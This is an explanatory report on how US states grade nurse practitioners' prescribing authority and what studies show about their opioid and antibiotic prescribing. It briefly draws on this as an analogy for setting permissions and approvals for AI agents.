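# Graded prescribing authority for nurse practitioners as a model for AI agent permissions

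## How is a nurse practitioner's authority to prescribe graded?

In the United States, state law decides whether a nurse practitioner may prescribe drugs alone, under a written agreement with a physician, or under a physician's supervision. A nurse practitioner (NP) is a registered nurse with at least a master's degree and national certification who may diagnose illness, order tests, treat patients and write prescriptions. The country had 375,650 NPs in January 2026, according to KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners*. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, proposed the same three grades for AI products that diagnose and treat patients, and the question of oversight they raised applies to any AI system that acts on someone's behalf. How far the model applies to AI depends on how the grades work, which is more complicated in state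 law than the three labels suggest.

Statutes usually regulate NPs as advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs), a class that also includes nurse midwives, nurse anesthetists and clinical nurse specialists. An NP certifies in a field such as family care, pediatrics or psychiatry, and many states let NPs prescribe only within that field. In most states a board of nursing licenses NPs. A separate medical board governs physicians, and some of the most heated arguments are about whether it should have any say over NPs.

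### Why states disagree about physicians

Physicians' organizations, including the American Medical Association, hold that NPs cannot practice medicine safely without some physician involvement. In *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) tells its members that where a state requires supervision, the physician keeps ultimate responsibility for the patient's care, and that ignorance of state rules can lead to malpractice suits and medical board investigations.

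NPs and their associations answer that they deliver safe care within their training, and that requiring a physician's involvement reduces patients' access to care. This is easiest to see in rural areas. For *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update*, Phillips (2026) surveyed nursing boards and nursing associations in every state, and nine states reported serious obstacles for new NPs who must first work under supervision. Respondents described a shortage of physicians in rural areas, high fees charged by collaborating physicians, and lost income during the supervised period. In *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training*, Farhat (2026) reported for NPR that strict rules push many advanced practice nurses to move to other states.

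Both professions have money at stake, which is a reason to read either side's account of safety with some care. Physicians collect the supervision fees. The insurer CM&F Group estimates in *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026) that NPs in states with full practice authority earn 12 to 15 percent more than those in restrictive states. The politics can also be close. Oklahoma's governor vetoed a bill to loosen supervision in 2024, arguing that NPs should stay under physician supervision, and vetoed another in 2025, but the legislature overrode the second veto.

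The dispute is over what the physician's involvement does in practice. Oversight that catches bad prescriptions makes patients safer in return for the fees and delays, but a physician who signs an agreement and seldom looks at it again adds very little safety. Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing what NPs prescribe in states with and without oversight. The main worry is opioid overprescribing.

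### The three tiers

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) publishes the usual classification of US states, *State Practice Environment*, which sorts them into full, reduced and restricted practice.

In full practice states, NPs have independent authority. The law permits all NPs to diagnose patients, manage their treatment and prescribe drugs, including controlled substances, and only the board of nursing licenses them. In reduced practice states, NPs have collaborative authority. The law requires a career-long, regulated agreement with another health provider, or limits the settings in which NPs may do some part of their job. In restricted practice states, NPs have supervised authority. The law requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider.

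Collaborative and supervised authority both usually rest on a written document, but Morrell and colleagues distinguish them by the relationship between the NP and the physician. Under collaborative authority the two work on equal or nearly equal terms, while under supervised authority the NP is the physician's subordinate and prescribes only because the physician has delegated the power. They add that supervised NPs may therefore receive closer oversight, though this varies with the state and the agreement.

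Becker's reported in *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) that, by mid-2026, AANP placed 27 states and the District of Columbia in the full tier, 12 states in the reduced tier and 11 in the restricted tier. Wisconsin's 2025 Act 17 then took effect on September 1, 2026, and the Wisconsin Hospital Association (WHA) reported in *Wisconsin Implements APRN Licensure* (2026) that the state had issued the new credential to thousands of nurses. Counting Wisconsin as a full-tier state changes the tally to 28, 11 and 11.

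The supervised tier has a larger share of NPs than of states, because it includes some of the largest states. California and Florida alone had about 74,000 NPs in KFF's data, a fifth of the national total.

The tiers are also rougher summaries of state law than AANP's definitions imply. New York is in the full tier, although an NP there needs a written agreement with a physician until reaching 3,600 hours of practice. Virginia's NPs can qualify to practice alone after three years, but the state is in the restricted tier. One likely reason is that its medical and nursing boards regulate NPs jointly, which by itself rules out the full tier. CM&F Group, using a looser definition, counts about 30 states with some form of full practice authority.

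### Which drugs, and whose involvement

AANP's labels mostly describe whose involvement an NP needs. State law also grades the drugs themselves, and does so separately.

US law sorts controlled substances, which are drugs open to abuse, into five schedules according to their risk of abuse and whether they have an accepted medical use. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Performance of Physician Assistants and Advanced Practice Registered Nurses* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill, Schedule II drugs have a high potential for abuse and accepted but severely restricted medical uses. Most strong opioids, such as oxycodone, are in Schedule II. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, so prescribers deal with Schedules II to V, where the risk of abuse falls as the number rises. Ordinary medicines such as antibiotics have no schedule. Anyone who prescribes a scheduled drug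 must also register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration.

The bluntest way to restrict an NP's prescribing is to withhold a whole schedule of controlled substances, as Oklahoma does with Schedule II. Other states use a formulary, or list of drugs. An exclusionary or "negative" formulary names the drugs an NP may not prescribe and allows the rest. Hawaii, where NPs practice independently, has a negative formulary that bars them from prescribing methadone for addiction treatment, stimulants for obesity, and anabolic steroids to enhance performance, among other things.

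States also limit quantity, usually by days' supply. Pennsylvania allows an NP to prescribe up to 30 days of a Schedule II drug and up to 90 days of a Schedule III or IV drug. West Virginia limits Schedule II prescriptions to a three-day supply. Georgia, which until recently barred NPs from prescribing any Schedule II drug, now lets physicians delegate authority to prescribe an emergency five-day supply of hydrocodone or oxycodone for adults. In Ohio, the limits depend on where the NP prescribes. An NP may prescribe Schedule II drugs from certain kinds of facility; elsewhere, the patient must have a terminal condition, a physician must have written the first prescription, and the supply may not exceed 72 hours.

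Some limits apply to physicians too, because they reflect the danger of the drug rather than a judgment about nurses. Kentucky limits every prescriber to a three-day supply of a Schedule II drug for acute pain. Tennessee, with exceptions, caps an opioid prescription at three days and a total of 180 morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that expresses doses of different opioids as the equivalent amount of morphine. Federal law once limited how many patients a prescriber could treat with buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction.

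Drugs and physician involvement are graded separately, so one NP can hold different kinds of authority at once. In Michigan, an NP can prescribe unscheduled drugs without a physician's delegation but needs it for drugs in Schedules II to V, and those prescriptions must carry the names and federal registration numbers of both the NP and the physician. Illinois grants independent authority after 4,000 hours of collaboration and 250 hours of further training. Even then, an NP may prescribe Schedule II narcotics only in a recorded consultation relationship with a physician, and the two must discuss the patients on opioids at least once a month.

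Oklahoma relaxed its rule on physician involvement without changing its rule on drugs. Since November 2025, an NP there with 6,240 hours of supervised prescribing can apply to prescribe without physician supervision. Quarles' *Expanding APRN Authority* points out that the new law adds no types of drug, and Schedule II drugs remain off limits. In Kentucky, NPs can prescribe controlled substances independently after four years under a collaborative agreement for those drugs, but the 72-hour limit still applies to most of their Schedule II prescriptions.

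### Inside a collaborative practice agreement

Where the law requires a physician's involvement, the physician and the NP together write and sign a document that details the NP's authority. This is usually a collaborative practice agreement in collaborative states and a protocol in supervised states. States require some topics and forbid others but, according to Morrell and colleagues, generally leave the parties wide latitude. Two NPs in the same town can therefore have quite different powers.

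The document mainly lists what the NP may do, especially which drugs the NP may prescribe. Alabama requires a protocol and formulary that both the nursing board and the medical board have approved. North Carolina's agreements must list the drugs, devices, tests and procedures the NP may prescribe, order or perform, and include a plan for emergencies. In Ohio, an NP's prescribing authority may not exceed that of the collaborating physician.

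Chart review comes next. The physician reads a sample of the NP's patient records after the fact, and the law often lets the parties decide how large the sample is. Virginia requires "periodic" review. Florida sets no fixed number of charts, according to a summary by the compliance company Zivian Health. North Carolina instead requires the NP and a new supervising physician to hold a documented quality review meeting every month for six months, and every six months after that.

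The physician must also be reachable. AAFP asks that the supervising physician, or a designated alternate in the same specialty, be available in person or electronically whenever the NP is seeing patients. Florida defines supervision as the ability to make contact by telephone and does not require the physician to be on site. In Alabama, if the NP has under two years of collaborative experience, the physician must attend in person for at least 10 percent of the NP's scheduled hours. A few states limit how many practitioners one physician can cover, so that the physician's attention is not spread too thin. The limit is the equivalent of six full-time practitioners in South Carolina and six NPs, or ten in psychiatry, in Virginia.

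Even under supervised authority, an NP rarely needs a physician's approval before a patient gets a prescription, except in specific cases set by the state. A Texas NP must consult the delegating physician before prescribing a controlled substance to a child under two, or before refilling any controlled substance beyond the first 90 days. In South Carolina, an NP may prescribe up to five days of a Schedule II narcotic but needs the physician's written agreement to write another prescription. New Jersey's joint protocols must specify whether the NP has to consult the physician before starting a patient on a controlled substance.

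Enforcement depends on how the protocol is stored. Florida's statute, as reproduced by LegalFix, requires the protocol to be kept on site at every location where the NP practices. Morrell and colleagues found the same requirement in Arkansas, where the agreement must also be produced when the nursing board asks for it. An inspector can then compare what the NP prescribed with what the document allowed. Texas requires both parties to review and re-sign the protocol at least once a year, which works somewhat like an expiry date.

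In Arkansas, if a collaborative agreement leads to complaints, the state medical board may review the role of the physician, the NP or both, and decide whether either is unable to meet the agreement's responsibilities without harming care. In Florida, the nursing board can discipline an NP for practicing beyond the scope of the license. In both states, the sanction falls on an identifiable person, who may lose the right to prescribe or supervise.

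### Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida today

Morrell and colleagues chose one state to represent each tier: Massachusetts for independent authority, Arkansas for collaborative and Florida for supervised. They used the rules from 2021 and 2022 and deliberately left out provisions in Massachusetts and Florida that did not fit the state's category. Phillips' survey of the law at the end of 2025 includes those provisions and also describes Arkansas differently.

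| | Massachusetts | Arkansas | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANP tier | Full | Reduced | Restricted |
| Oversight of a new NP's prescribing | Written guidelines with a supervising professional | Board-authorized agreement with a physician or podiatrist | Protocol under a physician's supervision |
| Controlled substances | Schedule II and below | Schedules II to V, with certain limits | Schedules II to V, subject to a negative formulary |
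| Route to independence | Two years of supervised practice | 6,240 hours, then an application | 3,000 hours within five years, primary care only |

Massachusetts is the clearest example of a state whose label leaves out a stage of prescribing authority. An NP there with less than two years of supervised practice must work under written guidelines that include a way to monitor the NP's prescribing, and each prescription must carry both the NP's and the supervisor's names. These requirements end after two years of supervised practice.

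In Arkansas, an NP with a written agreement may prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, with some limits, according to Phillips. Morrell and colleagues' older account, which said the state barred controlled substances from these agreements, is out of date. The NP must check the state's prescription-monitoring database each time before prescribing a Schedule II or III opioid. An NP who has worked 6,240 hours with a physician can apply to a state committee for full independent practice, without the agreement.

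Florida divides its NPs by specialty. Those in family medicine, general pediatrics or general internal medicine can register for autonomous practice once they have the required hours. All others work under a protocol for as long as they practice, with a seven-day limit on Schedule II drugs. Turitzin notes in *Can a Florida NP prescribe controlled substances?* that this limit does not apply to psychiatric medications. Only psychiatric nurses may prescribe controlled psychiatric drugs to minors. A bill before the Florida House in February 2026 proposed letting all advanced practice registered nurses do so, with a 30-day limit for those outside psychiatry.

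In all three states, an NP begins under oversight, and at least some NPs can leave it. The states differ in how long that takes and who qualifies.

### Where the nurse works, and what the nurse has done

In a little over half the states, an NP's authority to prescribe independently depends on where they practice, not on their experience. A newly certified NP in Oregon can prescribe independently from the first day, while an NP in Texas needs a physician's delegation regardless of experience.

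Other states base an NP's authority partly on experience. Phillips lists 21 that at the end of 2025 required a period of practice before granting an NP the fullest authority available there. New Jersey joined them in March 2026, with a rule that frees NPs in primary care and behavioral health from the joint protocol once they pass 5,000 hours, and Wisconsin followed in September. Not all of these rules lead to independence. Missouri's 1,000 hours, for example, only make an NP eligible to prescribe controlled substances under a physician's delegation.

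Nevada has one of the narrowest experience requirements. Its NPs practice independently from the start, except that those with less than two years or 2,000 hours of experience need a physician's protocol to prescribe Schedule II drugs.

California has a longer progression under Assembly Bill 890, signed in 2020. A new NP works under a "standardized procedure," a document that sets the NP's scope and supervision, for three years or 4,600 hours. The NP can then apply for a 103 certificate, named for the code section that creates it, and practice without supervision in defined group settings such as hospitals and clinics. After at least three more years at that level, the NP can apply for a 104 certificate and practice independently in any setting within the field of certification. The state began accepting applications for the 104 certificate in January 2026. AANP labels California "restricted,"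 which does not reflect how authority expands to more settings with experience.

All these rules are based on time, from 750 hours of prescribing mentorship in Colorado to 6,240 hours in Arkansas and Oklahoma. Some also require additional training, a mentor's attestation or a check that the license is in good standing. As Phillips describes them, none sets a threshold for prescribing errors, patients' outcomes or the results of chart review. In New York, an NP who prescribes carelessly but attracts no complaint qualifies after the same 3,600 hours as one who prescribes well. Hours are easy to verify and hard to dispute, which may be why legislatures prefer them, but they are weak evidence of skill.

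Legislatures can also take the authority back. New York's 3,600-hour rule was due to expire on July 1, 2026, which would have required experienced NPs to have written agreements again, regardless of their records. In May, the state extended the rule to July 2030, according to Dermatology Times' *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030* (2026).

Hospitals, employers and payers may restrict an NP's daily practice more tightly than state law does. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, warned that Medicare's billing rules may still require a collaborating physician after state law no longer does.

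### Why compare nurses with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a message, editing a file or issuing a prescription. A permission is a rule that allows or forbids a kind of action, and an approval is a person's consent to one particular action before the agent takes it. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. State legislatures have spent decades on a similar problem with nurse practitioners (NPs), who are skilled and usually right, and whom no physician has time to watch at every step. Morrell and colleagues give a narrower reason for the comparison, which applies only to medicine. They say that AI products, like NPs, may come to exercise independent judgment about patients, but will probably extend physicians' work more than replace it.

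## Do nurse practitioners with independent authority overprescribe?

On average, NPs prescribe about as carefully as primary care physicians, but they are more likely to be outliers who prescribe risky drugs far more or far less often than their colleagues. It is harder to tell whether physician oversight restrains the heavy prescribers, because the most quoted study on this point mainly compared states that let NPs prescribe strong opioids with states that did not.

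### How to compare opioid doses

Opioids differ widely in strength, so researchers and regulators compare doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME). Oxycodone is about one and a half times as strong as morphine, so a patient who takes 60 milligrams of oxycodone a day is taking 90 MME.

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised clinicians to avoid raising a patient's dose to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day or more unless they could carefully justify it. Tennessee's cap of 180 MME over three days is stricter. It allows an average of 60 MME a day, which equals 40 milligrams of oxycodone a day.

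MME measures only the dose, and 100 MME a day may be right for someone dying of cancer but dangerous for someone with a strained back. Researchers who have only the dose can find unusual prescribers, but they can't tell which of them are making mistakes.

### Who the outliers are

*Opioid Prescribing by Primary Care Providers* (Lozada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) looked for outliers in 2015 records from Medicare Part D, the drug benefit of the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. A random 20 percent sample of enrollees yielded 222,689 primary care prescribers: 156,161 physicians, 42,655 NPs and 23,873 physician assistants (PAs), who, like NPs, have less training than physicians but can legally prescribe.

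A prescriber counted as a potential overprescriber if they crossed any of three cutoffs during the year. The cutoffs were about two standard deviations above the average for all primary care prescribers, so crossing one marks a prescriber as far from the norm, whatever the reason.

| Cutoff | Physicians | NPs | PAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any opioid to more than 50% of patients (high frequency) | 1.33% | 6.34% | 8.84% |
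| At least 100 MME a day to more than 10% of patients (high dose) | 0.95% | 2.89% | 3.41% |
| More than 90 days of opioids to more than 20% of patients (long term) | 2.93% | 3.90% | 3.65% |
| At least one of the three | 3.8% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

NPs were about twice as likely as physicians to cross at least one cutoff. Lozada and colleagues then compared prescribers within the same state and adjusted for differences in their patients, such as age, disability and low income. They reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between two groups. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to how many times as likely the outcome is in one group as in the other.

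NPs had 2.96 times the odds of high-frequency prescribing that physicians had, and 1.66 times the odds of high-dose prescribing. Their odds of long-term prescribing were only 0.57 times those of physicians, so they were less likely than comparable physicians to keep many patients on opioids for months. When the researchers also adjusted for the number of illnesses patients had, which they could do for about 80 percent of prescribers, the odds ratios for frequency and dose fell to 2.26 and 1.29.

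In states that let NPs prescribe Schedule II drugs, the median NP prescribed an opioid to 10.8 percent of patients, compared with 14.9 percent for the median physician in roughly the same states. The averages were almost equal, at 17.0 percent for NPs and 16.4 percent for physicians. But NPs varied more, with a standard deviation of 20.1 percentage points versus 11.1 for physicians.

Some of that spread may be chance. The sample held only about a fifth of each prescriber's Medicare patients, and a prescriber with twelve patients in it would pass the 50 percent cutoff by giving opioids to seven. Extreme rates are more likely in small caseloads, and NPs tended to have smaller caseloads than physicians. The researchers required each prescriber to have at least 50 prescriptions in the sample, which excluded 48 percent of NPs but only 26 percent of physicians.

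### The 28-fold gap between states

Lozada and colleagues also sorted NPs by state law. They put eight states in the restricted group: Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Carolina and West Virginia. They described the other 42 states and the District of Columbia as allowing independent prescribing. In that second group, 7.5 percent of NPs were high-frequency prescribers, compared with 0.2 percent in the restricted group.

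After adjustment, the odds of high-frequency prescribing were 28.2 times as high for NPs and PAs in the "independent" states as for those in the restricted states (95 percent confidence interval, 19.7 to 40.4). The corresponding ratios for high-dose and long-term prescribing were 70.1 and 46.9. The researchers concluded that their findings supported laws limiting Schedule II prescribing by non-physicians.

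We can learn little about the effect of supervision from these very large ratios, mainly because most of the eight restricted states barred NPs from prescribing Schedule II drugs altogether, even with a physician's oversight. The federal government had moved hydrocodone combination pills, then the most commonly prescribed opioids, from Schedule III to Schedule II in October 2014, so in 2015 a ban on Schedule II covered both hydrocodone and oxycodone. NPs in those states could still prescribe weaker opioids such as tramadol, but they had little chance of prescribing an opioid to half their patients. At least half of the NPs in the restricted group prescribed no opioid to anyone in the sample, and only about a dozen out of 6,649 passed the 50 percent cutoff.

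The rules also varied among the 42 states that Lozada and colleagues call "independent." *High-Risk Opioid Prescribing and Nurse Practitioner Independence* (Cusimano and Maestas, 2024) counts only 18 states and the District of Columbia as having granted NPs full independence by 2014. *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing* (Currie, Li and Schnell, 2023) counts 11 states that let NPs prescribe controlled substances without a physician by 2005 and 16 more that changed their laws between 2006 and 2018, so at most 27 allowed it in 2015. At least 15 of the 42 states, and probably more than 20, therefore still required some physician involvement that year, including Texas, where NPs prescribe only under a physician's delegation. The headings in Lozada and colleagues' results table are more accurate than their text, since they divide states by whether the law "allows" NPs to prescribe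 Schedule II opioids.

Physicians' prescribing is another warning sign. Laws about NPs don't limit physicians, yet 2.48 percent of physicians in states that restricted NPs or PAs were high-frequency opioid prescribers, against 1.06 percent elsewhere. For long-term prescribing, the figures were 5.21 and 2.39 percent. One explanation is that patients who could not get an opioid from an NP got it from a physician, perhaps in the same clinic, in which case the restrictions partly shifted prescriptions from NPs to physicians. Another is that the restricted states, most of them in the South, had heavier opioid prescribing in general, which would mean the two groups of states differed in ways unrelated to NPs.

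The data also did not give the reason for each prescription, and the researchers had not requested hospice or palliative care claims, so an NP who mostly treated dying patients would look like an overprescriber. The researchers raised the possibility that NPs saw more patients with acute pain, or that drug companies had marketed opioids to them aggressively. Also, 2015 was near the peak of opioid prescribing in the United States, before many states passed the limits on days and doses that now apply to every prescriber.

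### Banning a drug and supervising its use

A ban and a supervision rule can look alike in a table of state laws, but they work differently. If a state bans NPs from prescribing a drug, their prescriptions for it fall to zero whether their judgment is good or bad, and patients have to find another prescriber or go without. Supervision leaves the decision with the NP and adds a check, usually a physician who reads a sample of charts afterward. Its effect depends on how many charts the physician reads and what happens when one looks wrong.

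Measuring the effect of supervision requires comparing NPs who may prescribe a drug only under a physician's agreement with NPs who may prescribe it independently. Lozada and colleagues instead grouped most NPs of both kinds together and compared them with NPs who mostly could not prescribe the drug at all. Their result is good evidence that bans reduce NP prescribing, which is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

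The same confusion could easily arise with AI agents. If a company removes an agent's ability to send payments, the agent will stop sending wrong ones, but that is a poor reason to believe that a person reviewing a sample of its payments would have caught the wrong ones.

Ladd, Sweeney and colleagues (2017) got a different result in *Opioid Prescribing by Nurse Practitioners in Medicare Part D*, which compared oxycodone and hydrocodone prescriptions per Medicare patient across states with different rules on physician involvement for NPs. The rules had the same association with prescribing by physicians and PAs, to whom they do not apply, as with prescribing by NPs. In a talk to nursing regulators, Muench (2021) summarized the pattern as higher prescribing by both groups in full practice states. This suggests that something else about those states, such as local habits or patients' health,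 explains much of the difference.

Lozada and colleagues replied that Ladd's team had blurred the comparison by grouping PAs with physicians. The grouping may explain a little of the disagreement, but Lozada's own sample had more than six physicians for every PA, so PAs are unlikely to have driven the combined figures.

Muench also cited a 2016 study by Schirle and McCabe that found the opposite, with more opioid prescriptions per person in states that required physician oversight. All of these comparisons look at different states at one time, which Currie and colleagues warn "could be misleading." In their data, NPs wrote the most controlled-substance prescriptions per person in states that had long given them independence, but general practice physicians also wrote more there than in the states that changed their laws later. A better test follows the same states before and after a change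 in the law.

### The study in California's debate

The 28-fold result soon entered the debate over a California bill. In September 2020, James Madara, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging him to veto Assembly Bill 890, which created the state's route to independent practice. The AMA told readers of its *Sept. 18, 2020* (2020) newsletter that NPs tend to prescribe "20 times more opioids" than physicians.

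The "more than 20 times" in Lozada and colleagues' summary compares the odds of being an outlier prescriber for NPs and PAs in one group of states with the odds for NPs and PAs in another. It does not compare them with physicians or measure the amount of opioids prescribed. NPs were about twice as likely as physicians to be outliers, but across the whole sample they gave opioids to a slightly smaller share of their patients, 15.0 percent against 16.9 percent.

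Newsom signed the bill on September 29. On October 9, the AMA revised the article version of its argument, O'Reilly's *3 big reasons why letting NPs practice independently is a bad idea*, to explain the research "more clearly." The revised article correctly compares NPs in states that allow independent prescribing with NPs in states that do not, but in it the AMA still says the first group prescribes 20 times more opioids. The average share of patients who received an opioid was 17.0 percent in one group and 3.8 percent in the other, about 4.5 times as high.

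A larger problem in both versions was that Lozada and colleagues left California off their list of eight restricted states. They therefore counted its NPs as "independent" prescribers in 2015, when those NPs worked under physicians' supervision. The AMA used the result to defend California's supervision rule, even though the state's NPs were in the group with more overprescribing.

The AMA argued more directly that NPs have less training. By its count, they get 500 to 720 hours of clinical training and physicians get 10,000 to 16,000. The bill partly addressed this by requiring three years of supervised work before an NP could practice alone, though a medical residency also has a set curriculum and formal teaching.

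The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favors lighter regulation, replied to Madara's letter in *Broaden the Scope*. It argued that the letter ignored other evidence, including a study that found no effect of full practice authority on opioid prescribing. It also pointed out that physicians stood to lose supervision fees, typically $5,000 to $15,000 a year from each NP. Later, *NP Autonomy May Reduce Opioid Deaths*, in the trade magazine Working Nurse, contrasted the AMA's warnings with research by Benjamin McMichael, who found lower opioid overdose mortality where NPs practiced independently.

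After Gov. Newsom signed the law, the California Medical Association maintained that physician-led care was safest and that access in underserved areas had not meaningfully improved in states with looser supervision (*CMA president issues statement in response to Gov. Newsom's signing*, 2020). The California Hospital Association welcomed the law and expected it to expand care in rural communities (*California Hospitals Applaud Gov. Newsom for Signing Legislation*).

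### The same average with a wider spread

Opioids are only one class of drug, and a high rate of opioid prescribing is not always a mistake. In 2023 Johnny Huynh, David Studdert and two colleagues used a closer measure of error, counting prescriptions that break the Beers Criteria, the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that doctors should usually avoid giving to people aged 65 and over. Examples include opioids, long-term use of some heartburn drugs, and sedatives such as Valium, which can impair memory and cause falls (Norton 2023, *It's as safe to get your prescription from a nurse practitioner*).

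Huynh's team used Medicare records from 2013 to 2019 to compare 23,669 NPs with 50,060 primary care physicians in 29 states that had given NPs authority to prescribe. Everyone in the study prescribed for at least 100 patients a year. After adjusting for experience, patient volume, patients' health risk, clinical setting, year and state, the team found that NPs wrote 1.66 inappropriate prescriptions per 100 and physicians wrote 1.68. The odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.01, so the study was large enough to rule out all but a very small difference.

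Individual prescribers varied widely around the average. NPs were about a third of the prescribers in the study but almost half of the worst tenth and half of the best tenth. Roughly 15 percent of NPs fell in each of these groups, compared with 7 or 8 percent of physicians. Prescribing also differed more between states than between the two professions within a state. Huynh told Stanford Health Policy, in *Nurse Practitioners Prescribing Medication for Older Patients*, that the lower performers "warrant attention" from the hospitals, clinics and regulators that oversee them.

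Lozada and colleagues' opioid data also show similar averages and a wider spread among NPs. Their three cutoffs count only the upper end, the end that matters for overdose, but a reader who sees only those figures may conclude that NPs in general prescribe more.

In *Beyond Titles*, an editorial on the study, Keller and Sarkisian (2023) concluded that restricting NPs would be unlikely to reduce inappropriate prescribing. They want health systems to find the heaviest prescribers in every profession and work with them. State rules based on hours of practice fit poorly with this approach because they treat the best and worst tenths of NPs alike.

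Keller and Sarkisian also noted that they had little information on individual patients and could not separate new prescriptions from refills, so another clinician may have started some of the bad prescriptions. A more important limit for the tiers is that all 29 states had granted NPs authority to prescribe, so the study compares NPs with physicians and cannot show whether NPs do better with a physician's oversight than without it.

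*Impact of State Nurse Practitioner Regulations* (2022) addresses that question more directly, using data on about nine million outpatient visits in 2016 and a similar number in 2018. Rates of potentially inappropriate prescribing were lower in full practice states than in others, and lower among NPs than among physicians. Like the opioid comparisons, the study compares different states, so it is weak evidence that independence improved prescribing. But its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that independence makes prescribing much worse.

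### Antibiotics and stimulants

NPs compare least well with physicians on antibiotics, which even supervised NPs can usually prescribe without asking anyone. *Comparison of antibiotic prescribing between physicians and advanced practice clinicians* (Hersh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) examined 43,935 visits for respiratory infections between 2010 and 2018. Patients were prescribed an antibiotic at 58 percent of visits that involved an NP or PA and 52 percent of visits with physicians. After adjustment, the odds of a prescription were 1.3 times as high at visits that involved an NP or PA. For illnesses that rarely need an antibiotic, such as colds, the odds ratio was 1.4, though its confidence interval extended down to 1.0.

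When they prescribed for ear, sinus and throat infections, both groups chose a recommended first-line drug only about half the time. The surveys behind the study sampled physicians' practices, so many of these NPs and PAs probably had a physician close by. A lack of physicians alone therefore does not explain the extra antibiotics.

Ali, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *The changing landscape of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions among advanced practice clinicians*, found that NPs wrote 65 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 Americans in 2011 and 161 in 2022, while the physicians' figure fell from 628 to 345. Much of the shift comes from growth in the number of NPs. In seven adjoining Southeastern states, NPs wrote 393 per 1,000 people in 2022. Six of the seven are in census divisions where, according to Currie and colleagues, no state let NPs prescribe controlled substances independently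 as of 2018. NPs therefore prescribed antibiotics most heavily in a region where the law generally required a physician's involvement. Physicians in those states also prescribed more antibiotics than the national average, so the region itself probably matters more than its rules for NPs. Ali and colleagues had no diagnoses, so they could not tell how many of the prescriptions were unnecessary. They report that earlier comparisons of how appropriately the two professions prescribe had mixed results.

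*Identifying and analyzing high-prescribers of opioids and antibiotics* compared prescribers in New York using 2023 Medicare data. NPs had 2.47 times the odds of family physicians of being high antibiotic prescribers, and PAs had 1.90 times the odds. Internal medicine physicians also had higher odds than family physicians, at 1.55, so specialty explains some of the variation. States that grant independence after a set number of hours assume that experience improves prescribing, but in these New York antibiotic data, each additional six years or so in practice was associated with about 60 percent higher odds across all prescribers.

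*A comparative study of antimicrobial prescribing practices for common infectious syndromes* had better evidence on appropriateness but far fewer cases, all from a single safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. NPs followed the guidelines for pneumonia more closely than physicians did. For urinary tract infections, treatment was both outside the guidelines and ineffective in 8 of the NPs' 48 cases (17 percent) and 15 of the physicians' 161 (9 percent), but the gap would close if a few of the NPs' cases had gone differently.

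Stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as Adderall and Ritalin, are in Schedule II, so they would be a useful test of how NPs handle controlled drugs other than opioids. *The Nurse Role in the Management of ADHD in Children and Adolescent*, a literature review, found only two studies that compared nurses' prescribing with physicians'. Neither showed a significant difference, but one had just 36 nurses and 34 doctors, too few to detect anything but a large gap.

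## What changed when states removed physician oversight?

After states removed physician oversight, patients found it easier to get care, and NPs probably prescribed somewhat more opioids. Researchers still disagree about the effect on total opioid prescribing. Of three large studies, one found a decrease, one found no change and one found an increase. The results differ mainly in how physicians responded.

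### How difference-in-differences works

All three studies use difference-in-differences to follow states before and after a change in the law. *Occupational Licensing and the Opioid Crisis* (McMichael, 2020) explains the method using two neighboring states, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Minnesota let NPs practice independently from 2015, and Wisconsin did not do so until 2026. The figures in this table are made up for illustration.

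| Opioid prescriptions per 100 people | 2014 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Wisconsin | 70 | 64 | −6 |

Minnesota's rate fell by 8, but the law can't have caused all of that drop, because Wisconsin's rate fell by 6 with no change in its law. The gap of 12 between the two states in 2016 doesn't measure the law's effect either, since the gap was already 10 in 2014. Difference-in-differences subtracts Wisconsin's change from Minnesota's: −8 − (−6) = −2. By this estimate, the law lowered prescribing by 2 per 100 people.

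This assumes that without the law, Minnesota would have changed as Wisconsin did. Suppose that before 2014 Minnesota's rate had been falling by 4 a year and Wisconsin's by 3. Minnesota would have reached 52 in 2016 anyway, and the law would have had no effect. Researchers look for such differences in the years before a law. They can also add a trend control, which estimates each place's own trend and measures the law's effect as a departure from it. Trend controls can mislead when a law's effect builds up over several years, because the effect can look like part of the trend.

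### A fall, no change and a rise

McMichael (2021) found that the amount of opioids each physician and NP prescribed in a year, measured in morphine milligram equivalents, fell by 5 percent when a state gave NPs independence. The study covered about 1.5 billion opioid prescriptions, roughly 90 percent of those that US outpatient pharmacies filled between 2011 and 2018. The fall was 7 percent for patients on government assistance other than Medicare and Medicaid, 6 percent for the commercially insured, 3 percent for Medicare patients and 2 percent for people who paid cash. Prescribing to Medicaid patients did not change significantly.

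He had expected independence to affect prescribing in two ways, possibly in opposite directions. It lets some people see a clinician when they could not before, and some of them will need opioids, so prescribing should rise. It also moves some patients from physicians to NPs, which lowers prescribing if NPs are more sparing with opioids. In his 2020 results, NPs' annual MME rose by about 3.5 percent, an estimate only weakly distinguishable from zero, while physicians' fell by about 5.8 percent. But in counties with an official shortage of providers throughout, NPs' MME rose by about 18 percent and the total did not fall, as one would expect if many of the patients had previously gone without care.

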